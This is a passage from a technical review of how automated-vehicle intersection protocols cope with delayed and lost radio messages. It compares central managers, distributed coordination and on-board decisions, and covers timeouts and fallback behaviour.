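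The longer bound delays other traffic only when a car does not use its permission. The manager removes each car from its list when the sensors detect that it has left, so if all three cars cross promptly, other traffic can go at about 19 seconds with either bound. If a car does not use its permission in one queue in a hundred, the extra 3.6 seconds adds an average of 0.036 seconds per queue.

A bound that is too short can stop traffic. For a single car waiting at the line, a 0.5-second bound gives a window of 3.5 seconds. If every Confirm took 4 seconds to arrive, the car would reject each one as expired and never cross, although there would be no collision.

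The bound must include the time needed to replace lost messages, which depends on how losses cluster. Suppose the manager repeats a Confirm every 0.1 seconds until a copy arrives, the latency is 20 milliseconds and the link loses 10% of messages. Five copies can arrive within 0.5 seconds, and 41 within 4.1 seconds. The two-state model of burst loss gives the following chances that no copy arrives within each period.

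| Average burst | No copy within 0.5 s | No copy within 4.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 messages (independent) | 1 in 100,000 | Practically never |
| 3 messages | 1 in 51 | 1 in 110 million |
| 8 messages | 1 in 17 | 1 in 2,100 |

A link that normally delivers in 20 milliseconds may therefore need a bound of several seconds. A long bound has little downside when messages arrive, so a designer can set a generous one.

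The protocol recovers slowly when a Confirm never arrives. The manager deletes any new Request from a car already on its list, assuming that the car has its Confirm or soon will. With a 4.1-second bound and a 3-second crossing time, a single waiting car stays on the list for 7.1 seconds. In the main simulations, cars repeated their Requests every 8 seconds. A car that repeats its Request just before the 7.1 seconds are up has to wait another 8 seconds to try again, about 15 seconds in total. The manager could instead answer the repeated Request by resending the same Confirm. This would be safe as long as the car ignores Confirms it has cancelled, because the copy grants only the original window.

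### A deadlock with one car and no lost messages

Zheng and colleagues show that a single car can be blocked on an otherwise empty road if it accepts a Confirm only when it answers the car's latest Request. The rule seems sensible because an older answer may rest on outdated information. In their example, the car repeats its Request every second, the manager makes decisions every second, and each message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive. The manager has been busy, and the car's first Request, number 0, is still waiting at time *k*.

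| Time | Car | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | Sends Request 1 because its timer has run out | Sends Confirm 0 in answer to Request 0 |
| *k* + 0.1 s | Rejects Confirm 0 because Request 1 is newer | Receives Request 1 |
| *k* + 1 s | Sends Request 2 | Sends Confirm 1 |
| *k* + 1.1 s | Rejects Confirm 1 because Request 2 is newer | Receives Request 2 |

The car sends Request 1 at *k* and receives the answer at *k* + 1.1 seconds, just after it has sent Request 2. The resend timer is longer than the 0.2-second radio round trip, but shorter than the round trip plus the wait for the manager's next round. This cycle therefore repeats forever, even though every message arrives.

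A longer timer would break this cycle. For the single-lane version, Zheng and colleagues used UPPAAL, a program that checks every state a timed model can reach, and found that the resend timer had to be at least twice the message lifetime, or the model could deadlock. But a long timer slows recovery when a message is actually lost, and a short one adds messages to a channel that may already be overloaded or jammed.

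The 2019 protocol removes the rule that caused the problem and lets a car accept any Confirm for its current crossing if the car's estimated arrival is within that Confirm's window. If the window of Confirm 0 runs from *k* to *k* + 1 seconds, the car accepts it at *k* + 0.1 and drives on.

Request 1 is then left over. The manager deletes it if the car is still on the list. If it arrives after the car has left, the manager may reserve the intersection for the car anyway. The car ignores the resulting Confirm, so nobody is in danger, but conflicting traffic may have to wait until the window ends. The manager could discard the leftover Request if it stored the numbers of completed crossings.

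### What the proofs depend on

The first part of the deadlock proof covers cars that wait for one another to clear the road. Cars with conflicting routes are never on the list together, and no car receives permission unless the front car in its lane does too, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that no circle of waiting cars can form. This part assumes no limit on latency.

A car and the manager could deadlock, each waiting for the other's message. To rule that out, the proof assumes every message arrives within a known delay bound. The manager also never waits for an acknowledgement, because it releases the intersection when the window ends.

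Liveness depends on the same bound on message delay, which ensures that a Confirm arrives while its window is open, and on the manager eventually considering every lane. No radio link can guarantee that bound, because a jammer or a radio shadow over a queue of cars can delay a message for longer than any chosen value. The affected cars may then wait indefinitely.

The liveness proof also leaves out full exit roads. Under the algorithm, a car gives up its permission if its exit lane has no space. Cars on four full roads around a block could each be waiting for the next road to clear, even if all four managers followed the protocol.

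Safety does not depend on the delay bound, because the car rejects a Confirm that arrives too late. This meets a goal that Zheng and colleagues set in their 2017 analysis, that a system should stay safe even when its delay estimates are wrong.

The safety proof is short. The manager's list never contains two cars with conflicting routes, so two such cars never enter the intersection together. This holds on the road only if every car that could be in the intersection is on the list, which depends on two conditions outside the proof.

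One assumption is that the clocks agree. If a car's clock is 0.3 seconds slow, the car may enter 0.3 seconds after the manager has released the intersection to other traffic. Zheng and colleagues do not list synchronised clocks among their assumptions, but *Analysis of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Protocol Design for Distributed Intersection Management* (Huang, 2025) does, for a system in which cars coordinate without a manager.

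The design also assumes that the roadside sensors work. A car that enters just before its window ends will still be crossing afterwards, and the manager keeps it on the list only because the sensors have detected it. If they miss it, the manager may send another car across its path.

A small margin after the window allows for clock differences and slow detection. In the single-lane version, the manager waited for a timer set longer than the window before it admitted other traffic. The 2019 version dropped this timer and releases the intersection exactly when the window ends. A designer could restore the margin by extending the wait by the sum of the largest clock difference and the longest detection time. As an illustration, if these were 10 and 100 milliseconds, the manager would wait another 110 milliseconds, and only when a car had not used its permission. A margin does not help if the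 sensors miss a car completely.

### What the simulations tested

Zheng and colleagues simulated one intersection with 300 vehicles and a grid of nine with 1,200. Each approach had separate lanes for left turns, right turns and through traffic. They drew message delays from a bell curve with a mean between 0 and 2 seconds and a standard deviation equal to the mean. The delay bound was 4.1 seconds. There were no collisions or deadlocks. Average message delays of up to 0.5 seconds did not lengthen journeys much.

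The simulation produced no deadlocks, but this is limited evidence because every message arrived within the delay bound assumed in the proof. Zheng and colleagues shortened any random delay longer than 4.1 seconds to 4.1 seconds, which affected about 15% of messages at an average delay of 2 seconds. The tests therefore do not show how the protocol recovers from a Confirm that never arrives.

The runs with heavy traffic were also short. At 0.5 vehicles per second at each of the grid's twelve entrances, all 1,200 vehicles arrived within about 200 seconds. The average journey took 146 seconds even without delay, so queues may still have been growing when the last vehicle arrived.

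Confirming whole queues probably explains much of the tolerance to delay. If a car needs 3 seconds to cross and each Confirm takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, confirming one car at a time takes 3.5 seconds per car, which cuts capacity by 14%. With one Confirm for a queue of three, the cars take 9.5 seconds instead of 9, which cuts capacity by only 5%. The single-lane version confirmed only front cars, and Zheng and colleagues found that its journey times rose considerably with delay, especially in heavy traffic. When they removed the protection against delay from that version, deadlocks appeared in the simulation.

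The 2019 study also compared the protocol with three kinds of adaptive traffic light, which choose the next green phase based on queue lengths. The table gives average journey times in seconds across the nine intersections, using the best of the three lights for each traffic pattern.

| Vehicles per second at each entrance (north–south, east–west) | Best adaptive light | Protocol | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
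| 0.1, 0.1 | 71.0 | 61.4 | 14% |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 122.1 | 91.2 | 25% |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 150.8 | 121.7 | 19% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 160.2 | 145.9 | 9% |

Zheng and colleagues ran this comparison with zero communication delay, but they infer from separate delay tests that the protocol would also beat the lights under normal radio conditions. That is plausible at the two middle traffic levels, where the advantage is large, but the 9% advantage in the heaviest traffic leaves little room for delay. The single-lane version could already be slower than an ordinary fixed-time light when traffic was heavy and equal in all directions.

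### Sending a trajectory or negotiating one

In *Optimization-Based Approach for Resilient Connected and Autonomous Intersection Crossing Traffic Control* (2022), Lu, Jung and Kim tested their scheme over an imperfect radio link and compared it with traffic lights. Their planner, from the South Korean research university DGIST, calculates the fastest trajectory each vehicle can take within a set of safety constraints. A separate procedure for exchanging messages between vehicles and the intersection handles delayed and lost packets. They ran the tests in Veins, which simulates traffic and radio together.

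The scheme performed substantially better than conventional traffic lights, even when packets were occasionally late or lost. The advantage was clearest in light and medium traffic. This is more direct evidence of a benefit on a real link than Zheng and colleagues provide, but the comparison was with a conventional light, which is probably easier to outperform than an adaptive one.

Sending a trajectory gives the planner finer control than sending a window, but makes timely delivery more important. A car can still use the rest of its window if the Confirm arrives two seconds late, but if a trajectory arrives that late, the car has already missed the start of it and needs a new one unless the planner has allowed for the delay.

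The car can also propose the trajectory itself. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, each car sends the controller a planned path and speed. The controller replies with the times when the car may enter and leave each part of the intersection. If the proposal fits those times, both sides treat it as accepted. Otherwise the car calculates a later crossing and tries again. The controller can only move the crossing later, so the negotiation cannot go back and forth forever.

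Each rejection requires another round trip, and the car has to finish negotiating before it leaves a marked stretch of road. In the experiment, this stretch was 2 metres long and the cars drove at up to 1 m/s, so each had at least two seconds. Only one car can negotiate at a time, so a slow exchange also leaves less time for the cars behind it. Four scale cars ran for more than an hour without a collision, until a battery ran out. The track measured only 11 by 8 metres, so the test provides little evidence of how the exchange would perform over a weak or crowded link.

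### Retransmission and network coding

All these exchanges need a way to replace lost messages. With retransmission, the receiver reports a missing packet and the sender transmits it again. If the latency is *L* each way and the same packet fails *k* times in a row, it arrives after at least

*L* + 2*kL*

At 10 milliseconds each way, two failures increase the packet's delay from 10 to 50 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a window lasting several seconds. At 200 milliseconds each way, the same failures increase it from 200 milliseconds to 1 second. Many systems also deliver packets in order, so newer packets that have already arrived must wait for the missing one.

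Network coding sends extra information in advance. In the simplest case, the sender transmits packets *A* and *B* and a third containing their sum. The receiver can work out both originals from any two of the three, so it can recover one lost packet without a retransmission.

Zaher, Solovey and Cohen (2026), in *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems*, compared retransmission with an adaptive form of network coding in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, where a car pulls out from behind a truck that hides an oncoming car. The overtaking car must receive 25 packets from the oncoming car within 5.5 seconds to abort in time. The round trip took 0.4 seconds, and packet loss fell from 90% to 10% as the cars approached each other. Over 1,000 runs with each method, the car met the deadline about 80% of the time with network coding and about 60% with retransmission.

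Coding therefore halved the number of failures, but a failure rate of one in five is still far too high for a safety system. The simulated link was also simpler than a real one, with independent losses over short periods, constant latency and acknowledgements that always arrived. The requirement for 25 packets was a modelling choice, and it suits coding because the information is spread over many packets.

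A central planner mostly sends and receives shorter messages. A Confirm fits in one packet, and coding a single packet amounts to sending copies of it. Coding would help more with a long trajectory that takes several packets. For position reports, sending a new measurement is usually more useful than resending an old one.

Late reports are still useful if the planner applies them to the time they describe. In a second experiment by Zaher and colleagues, ten simulated robots estimated their positions partly from measurements sent by other robots. Treating late measurements as current made the estimates noticeably worse. When the software stored the last second of data, inserted each late measurement at the time on its timestamp and recalculated from there, the error stayed close to what it was without delay. An intersection manager could use the same method to track cars.

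Sending copies in advance saves the round trip but fills the channel. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* reports that the channel was busy more than 90% of the time when there were at least 40 vehicles per kilometre and every vehicle sent more than one extra copy of each message. Requests and Confirms are much rarer. If each car sends one Request and receives one Confirm, an intersection that handles 2,000 vehicles an hour needs about 1.1 of these messages per second. Sending three copies of each raises that to 3.3 per second, while thirty cars send 300 position reports per second. A designer can therefore repeat Requests and Confirms with little effect on the channel, but should be careful about repeating position reports.

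The timing of the copies matters as much as their number. *BC-DIR* (2026) describes a coding method for V2X links with burst loss. The sender transmits the original data first, then uses the deadline to decide when to add repair packets and how many. Timing also matters for plain copies. If 10% of messages are lost, in bursts averaging eight messages, and the sender transmits ten messages a second, three copies sent 0.1 seconds apart all fail 7.7% of the time. Sending them a second apart reduces this to 0.9%, and the last copy can still arrive well within a 4.1-second bound.

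## Choosing between central, distributed and on-board decisions

A designer who struggles to get messages to and from a central intersection manager could remove the manager. In distributed coordination, vehicles exchange messages to settle order and timing among themselves. In on-board decision-making, each vehicle relies on its own sensors and software for every decision and uses V2X only as extra information. Switching between the three arrangements changes which messages have to arrive and what happens when one does not, but it does not improve the link, because all three use the same radios.

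### The case for each arrangement

A central planner receives reports from every approach, so it can choose a crossing order that suits the whole junction. In heavy traffic, the tree-search planner in Ormándi's comparison moved vehicles nearly twice as fast as the distributed rule. The planner's antenna also usually has a clearer radio path to the cars than the cars have to one another. Because one computer keeps the only list of permissions, two cars cannot receive conflicting permissions unless that list is wrong.

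With distributed coordination, a junction needs no computer of its own, and no single failure stops all its traffic. Azimi, Bhatia and colleagues make both points in *Reliable Intersection Protocols Using Vehicular Networks* (2013), and consider a manager at every intersection too expensive to be practical.

Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017), in *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, add that wireless failures make a central manager undesirable. That argument is weak by itself, because cars that communicate with one another also use wireless links. They mention an earlier central supervisor that let cars drive freely and overrode them only to prevent a collision, so a lost override message could cause a crash. A manager that makes cars wait for permission avoids this risk, because a car doesn't need a message to stop.

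The case for deciding on board is that an automated car has to detect pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that have no radio anyway. If it can cross safely using its own sensors, it can still drive when a message is late, though with less information. However, its sensors cannot detect traffic round corners, so without messages it has to approach a blind junction slowly and cannot arrange a closely timed crossing with a car it has not yet detected.

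### What no exchange of messages can guarantee

Without the manager, vehicles must still reach agreement over a link that loses messages. Computer scientists study this problem through a puzzle that Gray introduced in 1978, usually called the two generals problem. Two generals on separate hilltops want to attack an enemy in the valley between them. Neither will attack unless sure that the other will attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

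The first general sends "attack at dawn" but cannot tell whether the message arrived. The second general replies but cannot tell whether the reply arrived, so the first has to confirm it, and so on. Halpern and Moses show in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that no number of confirmations is enough to guarantee a coordinated attack.

The proof starts by supposing that some exchange of messages ends with both generals attacking. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it had been lost. The other general must then attack without receiving it, or the sender would attack alone. So the last message was unnecessary. The same argument removes the message before it, and eventually all of them, which leaves two generals who attack without any communication. *Common knowledge revisited* states the conclusion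 as a theorem that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains why more replies do not help. Each delivery adds one more level of "A knows that B knows", but the generals need infinitely many levels. This holds even if the messenger gets through every time, because the generals cannot rule out that he was captured.

Two cars at a junction, or a car and a manager, can never both be certain that they agree on the order when messages can be lost. The cars can still cross safely because they do not have to act at the same moment. One of them only has to stay out, and a one-sided rule can ensure that. No car enters without permission, and a car that gives permission stays out from the moment it sends the message, whether or not the message arrives. If the message is lost, both cars wait. Zheng and colleagues' protocol has a default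 of this kind, in which a car without an open time window stops.

Halpern and Moses also proved that messages over such a link cannot create common knowledge. The default therefore has to be one that both cars hold before they communicate, such as a traffic rule or a timetable based on synchronised clocks. A safe default can still leave both cars waiting, so liveness depends on some message eventually getting through or on a default that gives each car a turn.

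### Two cars that brake until they agree

Savic and colleagues designed an algorithm for two cars that may lose an unknown number of messages in a row. It works in rounds of, for example, 100 milliseconds:

1. Each car regularly broadcasts a "heartbeat" with its position, speed and acceleration.
2. As a car nears the point where it could no longer stop before the intersection, it sends an ENTER message instead. This contains its lane, its intended exit and its predicted time to the intersection. The trigger is very cautious, at a probability of one in a billion.
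3. The car brakes hard enough to stop before the paths cross until it has received the other car's ENTER and a heartbeat acknowledging its own.
4. The car with the shorter predicted time then goes first, and an identification number settles ties. The other car slows down and waits for an EXIT message.

If the worse-affected car misses *f* messages in a row, reaching agreement takes

2 × (*f*/2, rounded up) + 3

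rounds. That is 0.3 seconds with no losses, 0.7 seconds with three and 2.3 seconds with twenty. The designer does not have to choose a delay bound, because the cars simply keep braking for as long as the losses last. After a long enough burst, both have stopped, and the identification numbers decide who goes.

Savic and colleagues estimated the delay using packet losses that other researchers had measured between General Motors cars. Even when each loss had a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, which makes the average burst last a second, the added delay was much shorter than the few seconds a crossing takes. The measurements came from test freeways, some with tunnels and bridges, and losses may be worse at a built-up street corner.

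The two generals result still applies to this algorithm. In both worked examples, an ENTER message is lost first, and the two cars then start following the agreed order in the same round. But if only one acknowledgement is lost, one car can start following the order while the other is still braking. This is harmless if the braking car was due to yield. If the braking car was due to go first, it will cross late, and the other car may have slowed only enough for the original timing. The yielding car therefore has to stay ready to stop until it receives EXIT, whatever the schedule.

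The algorithm handles only two cars, and Savic and colleagues leave larger numbers to future work. It also assumes that at least one heartbeat has arrived. If neither car has received a heartbeat from the other, nothing triggers braking, and Savic and colleagues recommend radar or cameras for that case.

### Asking other cars for permission

*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* uses the ordinary traffic rules as its default. A car that wants to turn left across a priority road must ask every car with a higher priority for permission. A car that grants the request gives up its priority and stays out of the junction until the turning car has left. Without these grants, the normal right of way applies, which all the cars know in advance.

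In an earlier version of the protocol, each grant expired after a set time. This prevented a lost message from blocking the junction forever, but it was dangerous if a car stopped halfway across, because crossing traffic could enter when the grant expired. The 2019 version replaced the timer with a RELEASE message that the car sends after leaving. If this message is lost, the waiting car uses position data to work out that the road is clear.

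Zheng and colleagues use roadside sensors for this job. Cars that rely on each other's position broadcasts may lose the RELEASE and the position data together, for instance when a building blocks both signals, which would leave the waiting car safe but stuck. The study suggests cameras or laser scanners as an alternative source.

The researchers simulated only left turns across a priority lane, and each car could hold only one grant at a time. Preliminary results showed fewer dangerous situations and collisions. The protocol seems most useful for exceptions like this one, where a car goes out of turn, because asking several cars for permission at every crossing would require many more messages.

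### Crossing on a single message

Some distributed schemes need no grants or acknowledgements. In the protocols by Azimi and colleagues, each car broadcasts ten times a second which grid cells it will cross. The car that arrives first has priority. A car with lower priority may drive into the junction, but must stop before the first cell it shares with a higher-priority car.

This rule prevents deadlock inside the junction because no car ever stops in a cell that a higher-priority car needs. The car with the highest priority can therefore always move, and once it leaves, the car with the next-highest priority can move. A more advanced version also lets a lower-priority car go first if it will reach the shared cell at least two seconds before the higher-priority car.

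In simulation, the advanced version cut the average delay by 86% compared with a traffic light with a ten-second green phase. There were no collisions, even with a radio model that included fading. Azimi and colleagues explain this by the small amount of information a car needs. One message from each approaching car is enough to reveal a conflict, and a car has at least half a second in which to receive it. If each message arrives with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* arrives is

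1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The formula assumes that messages are lost independently, so at 10% loss the chance of missing five in a row is 1 in 100,000. As with repeated Confirms, the chance is much higher when losses come in bursts, rising to 1 in 17 if the bursts average eight messages.

Such a failure is serious because these cars keep driving when they receive no messages. In an example from Azimi and colleagues, heavy packet loss prevents a car from detecting one with higher priority, so it enters without slowing down and hits the other car. Savic and colleagues' cars brake during a burst of packet loss if they have already received messages from each other. Azimi and colleagues suggest adding cameras and radar where losses are high.

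Ormándi's priority-to-the-right rule needs even less communication, because one received message contains all the data a car needs to apply it. Each car uses the ordinary position broadcasts to calculate the other cars' distance from the centre of the junction, their direction and their arrival time, with a safety margin added. A car at a relative heading of 225 to 315 degrees is coming from the right and has priority.

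In traffic below the junction's capacity, the rule cut the average time at the junction by 6.8 seconds, or 29%, compared with a four-way junction without control. The variance of journey times fell by 99%. Such a large drop suggests that a few cars at the uncontrolled junction waited a very long time, which would also have raised the average. The comparison supports the rule over no control, but gives little evidence of how it would compare with a manager or a good traffic light.

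Ormándi also reports that the rule prevented collisions when one vehicle sent false data, and demonstrated it in real cars as a driver aid. Like any scheme that depends on messages from the other car, the rule still needs a safe response for when none arrive. It also needs a tie-break for when cars arrive from all four sides at once, since each then has another on its right, and all four cars must calculate that tie-break in the same way.

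### Acting only on what a car can know

Each scheme above starts with a rule, which is then checked for safety. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) instead derives the rule from the condition that a car may go only if it knows that its move is safe. A car "knows" a fact if that fact is true in every situation consistent with what the car has sensed and the messages it has received.

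Their model runs in rounds, and the lanes take turns having first priority. The car at the front of each lane broadcasts its lane and intended exit. Each car then goes through the higher-priority lanes one by one and lists the moves that cars there might make. If it has received a broadcast from the car in a lane, it works out whether that car will go and, if so, lists its move. If it has received nothing, it lists every move that a car there could make without conflicting with the moves already listed. It goes only if its own move is compatible with the whole list.

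Silence therefore makes a car more cautious but does not always stop it. If no car can send, the lanes take turns by the clock, as under a traffic light. Alpturer and colleagues prove that this is optimal when there is no communication. When cars announce their intentions, more of them can go in the same round. A protocol is optimal in this sense if no safe protocol using the same messages can make the same choices up to some moment and then let extra cars go. This does not guarantee the shortest average delay, which they did not simulate.

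The approach also handles older cars without radios, because a car that never sends looks the same as one whose transmitter has failed. This is a practical advantage over schemes that require every car to take part.

The proofs cover transmitters that fail permanently or drop occasional messages. In both cases, a message reaches either all the cars at the front of their lanes or none of them. On a real link, one car may receive a message that another misses. Alpturer and colleagues believe that their techniques also work when receivers fail, but an example with three cars shows that the published rule would have to change.

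Suppose cars drive on the right, and priority goes first to the car from the north, then to the car from the south, then to the car from the east. The car from the north announces a right turn. The car from the south receives this message and goes straight on, leaving by the north road. The car from the east needs to turn right into the same road, but has missed the message. It therefore allows for every move the car from the north could make, including a left turn across the path of the car from the south. It predicts that the car from the south will wait, so it drives off, and the two collide at the entrance to the north road. The car from the east wrongly assumed that the car from the south had missed the message too. A safe rule for a real link has to allow for other cars having received messages that this car missed.

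### Vehicles that decide for themselves

On-board designs depend less on the radio link. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained driving software by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties over many simulated trips. Each car chose its own speed and lane changes, using its own sensors and delayed information from its neighbours. In the main version, the delay during training varied randomly between zero and five time steps. A safety filter checked each command and adjusted any that were unsafe.

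In dense traffic, the filter's average intervention rate (how often it had to correct what the learned software proposed) was 18.7% without communication and 11.4% with it. The lower rate suggests better decisions, but it doesn't measure how many crashes were avoided.

Training with delays seemed to reduce collisions. In 50 simulated test runs with a fixed delay of two steps, Smith and colleagues' method had 2 collisions when trained at that delay, while a similar method that ignored delay in training had 15. On a miniature three-lane highway with one-tenth-scale cars, the version trained with random delays had no collisions. Without communication, the cars took 7–9% longer and had one collision when the track had one obstacle and one when it had two, but these counts are too small to compare. The Wi-Fi link also had a latency of only 10–20 milliseconds, while Smith and colleagues expect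 50–200 milliseconds on full-scale networks.

In *Defer to Plan*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that combines laser-scanner data from the car with data from the roadside and learns how much weight to give each source. When the roadside data arrived 600 milliseconds late, the average distance between the planned path and the reference path rose by 2.34%, from 0.599 to 0.613 metres.

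Li and colleagues attribute this small loss to the model relying more on the car's own sensors when the roadside data are old. The roadside data may also have had little influence on these paths even when fresh. Li and colleagues do not report the model's error without roadside data, which would help separate the two explanations. This test also only compared the delayed plans with reference paths and did not use them to steer a car. For the tests where the model did drive, Li and colleagues report no results with added delay.

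Most cooperative driving methods assume an ideal channel or a fixed delay, according to *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Training with random delays, as Smith and colleagues did, is therefore a useful step forward.

Neither study tests central control. In both, the car always has a command from its own software, and a late message only makes one input less accurate. With a central planner, the late message may be the command itself or the permission the car needs to enter. Cars in a planned crossing also depend on one another to keep to the plan, whereas Smith and colleagues tested highways without crossing traffic. The small loss at 600 milliseconds is a good reason to use V2X as extra information, but it doesn't show that an intersection manager could tolerate the same delay.

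### When local decisions work against each other

Cars that each make sensible decisions can still produce a bad result for the group, or even for themselves. In *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing*, Saifullah and Palmer (2025) simulated 15 to 55 cars travelling through a network of 86 junctions with 6 or 20 temporary blockages. In one version, a car that had waited eight seconds at a blockage switched to the shortest alternative route but kept no record of the blockages it had met. The new route could lead to a second blockage, and the detour around that one could lead back to the first. Some cars circled like this until the simulation ended.

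| How cars respond to blockages | Average journey | New routes per car |
|---|---|---|
| No blockages | 19.4 s | 0 |
| Wait until the road clears | 36.2 s | 0 |
| Choose a new route, with no memory | 105.0 s | 9.8 |
| Choose a new route, with a shared list of blockages | 32.6 s | 1.7 |

In the runs with 55 cars and 20 blockages where all traffic crossed the network from left to right, the average journey rose to 186 seconds for cars without memory, compared with 55 seconds for cars that waited. The set-up favoured waiting because blockages normally cleared after ten seconds, so a car that changed route after eight seconds had little to gain. This also helps to explain why even the shared list saved only 10% compared with waiting.

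These loops occurred because the cars kept no record of past blockages. A central route planner without such a record could also send cars in circles, but it would need only one list to prevent this. With distributed planning, each car needs its own copy of the list. Saifullah and Palmer's simulation delivered every announcement to every car, but on a real link some cars would miss announcements and could still drive into a loop.

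This study concerns routes through a network, but cars at a single junction can also act on different information, as in the example with three cars. Deciding more often does not fix this if the cars base their decisions on different messages.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table summarises how the arrangements differ when each has a sensible design.

| | Central planner | Distributed coordination | On-board decisions with V2X |
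|---|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | The manager or its antenna can stop the whole junction | No single computer, though one silent car can hold up others | Each car depends on its own sensors and software |
| Messages that must arrive | A request and an answer for each car, if nothing changes | At least one from every car on a conflicting route, sometimes with a reply | None, if the car can cross without them |
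| Traffic efficiency | Potentially the best in heavy traffic | Good in light traffic | Limited by what the car can see when messages are missing |
| Computing load | Can grow quickly with the number of cars | Small in each car for simple rules | Heavy in each car, mostly for perception |
| Effect of a lost message | The car waits, if entry requires permission | The car brakes or drives on, depending on the default | The car uses older information or its sensors alone |

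The first row slightly overstates the case for distributed coordination. Cars without a manager still share a radio channel and usually a satellite positioning system, so a jammer can disrupt all of them at once. Ormándi also lists two problems that central and distributed schemes share. Both need most vehicles to have radios, and both are vulnerable to "ghost" vehicles, which exist only in false messages.

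Counting messages can understate how many deliveries must succeed, because one broadcast may have many intended receivers. Coordinating 12 cars through a central manager takes 24 deliveries, 12 for requests and 12 for answers. Without a manager, if every car has to hear from every other, 132 deliveries must succeed, even though the cars may send only 12 broadcasts. If each delivery has an independent 1% chance of failure, everything arrives the first time in 79% of cases with a manager and 27% without one. The real gap is smaller because only cars on conflicting routes need to hear from one another, although those cars are also the most likely to have a building between them.

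Evidence on traffic efficiency is thin, because only one of these studies, Ormándi's comparison of five algorithms, directly tests central against distributed control. Without added noise, average speed was higher with the tree-search planner than with the priority-to-the-right rule in heavy traffic, but lower in light traffic. This is plausible, since choosing a good order matters most when many cars are waiting. However, average speed does not measure safety.

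Castiglione, Falcone and colleagues (2021) argue in *Cooperative Intersection Crossing Over 5G* that a central planner may be unable to gather all the data and solve a large optimisation problem in time. This applies to planners that search for the best order or trajectories, and much less to one that handles requests in order of arrival. On-board decisions also take time to compute. Li and colleagues' model takes 177 milliseconds per decision on a single graphics card, and 90% of that time goes to perception. A car that relies on its own sensors has to do most of this work with or without V2X.

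### Which arrangement suits which junction

A central planner works best at a busy junction with several lanes, where a good crossing order saves enough time to justify the equipment. It needs an antenna with a clear view of every approach, and most vehicles need radios. Ormándi similarly reserves central control for major intersections and recommends simpler distributed rules for small ones.

Distributed coordination suits junctions where only a few cars meet at a time and have a clear radio path to one another. Two cars meeting on open country roads are close to the case that Savic and colleagues analysed. Distributed coordination is a poor choice for a city corner with tall buildings, even in light traffic, unless roadside equipment relays the messages.

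On-board decisions suit junctions with pedestrians, cyclists and many vehicles without radios, and places where the link is often unavailable. Traffic will probably flow less smoothly than under a good central plan, but the designer does not have to prove that a particular message will arrive in time.

These arrangements also combine well. Castiglione and colleagues centralised only the exchange of information. In their tests at the AstaZero site in Sweden, each vehicle sent its position and speed over a trial 5G network to a nearby server, which passed them on to the others. The vehicles formed a virtual queue ordered by distance from the centre of the junction, and each calculated its own acceleration so that only one at a time would occupy the area where paths cross. Two cars and a truck crossed successfully, though a human drove the truck in the run they describe.

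A vehicle's state took an average of 70 milliseconds to reach the server and return, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre. In a small comparison over a public 4G network, the average was close to 200 milliseconds, or 2.8 metres of travel at that speed. This hybrid gets messages round corners and keeps the calculations in the vehicles. However, the server is still a single point of failure, and allowing only one vehicle at a time would limit capacity at a busy junction.

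Alpturer and colleagues' method allows a different combination, in which a traffic light sets the default and cars may go against it only when they know their move is safe. Cars without radios always obey the light, and all other cars do the same when messages stop. This is attractive while V2X is being introduced gradually, because the junction never performs worse than it would with its existing light alone. The method would still need a version of its rule that works when only some cars receive a message.

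A designer can also let a central planner set the crossing order while each car can still stop if its own sensors detect danger. This would rule out the "close calls" in Dresner and Stone's scheme. The planner would have to leave gaps wide enough for each car to confirm with its sensors that crossing is safe, and the junction would lose some capacity as a result. Stopping inside the junction can also endanger other cars, so the planner and the cars need a shared emergency procedure in place before any message fails.

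## Deciding what vehicles do when the link fails

A fallback is what a vehicle does by itself when the messages it relies on stop or cannot be trusted. The designer has to specify in advance how long the vehicle waits before treating the link as lost, what it does then, and how it rejoins the plan, because a vehicle that has lost contact cannot receive instructions.

### How long to wait

At first, a car cannot distinguish a short burst of lost packets from a permanent failure. It therefore needs a timeout, the length of silence after which it treats the link as lost. A short timeout makes cars brake for bursts that would have ended on their own, while a long one leaves the car less road to stop in.

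A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 4.5 m/s² needs

15² / (2 × 4.5) = 25 metres

to stop. If it first waits half a second, it travels another 7.5 metres, so it needs 32.5 metres in total. The table compares this cost with the number of false alarms on a link that carries ten messages a second and loses 10% of them, using the two-state model of burst loss.

| Timeout | Distance to stop, including the wait | False alarms, bursts averaging 3 messages | False alarms, bursts averaging 8 messages |
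|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 29.5 m | Every 6.8 s | Every 10 s |
| 0.5 s | 32.5 m | Every 15 s | Every 14 s |
| 1 s | 40 m | Every 115 s | Every 27 s |
| 2 s | 55 m | Every 1.8 hours | Every 101 s |

Raising the timeout from half a second to a second lets a vehicle travel 7.5 metres further before it responds to a lost link. The longer timeout removes nearly nine in ten false alarms with the shorter bursts but only half with the longer ones, so the right timeout depends on the burst lengths at the site.

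The timeout matters most for cars that need regular commands or position data. A car with a confirmed time window can cross without further messages, and one without a Confirm stops by default. A long timeout also does little harm if the car has not started its manoeuvre. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026), a car that wants to change lanes repeats its request every 100 milliseconds. If it gets no answer within a second, it gives up and can stay in its lane.

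### The last point at which a car can stop

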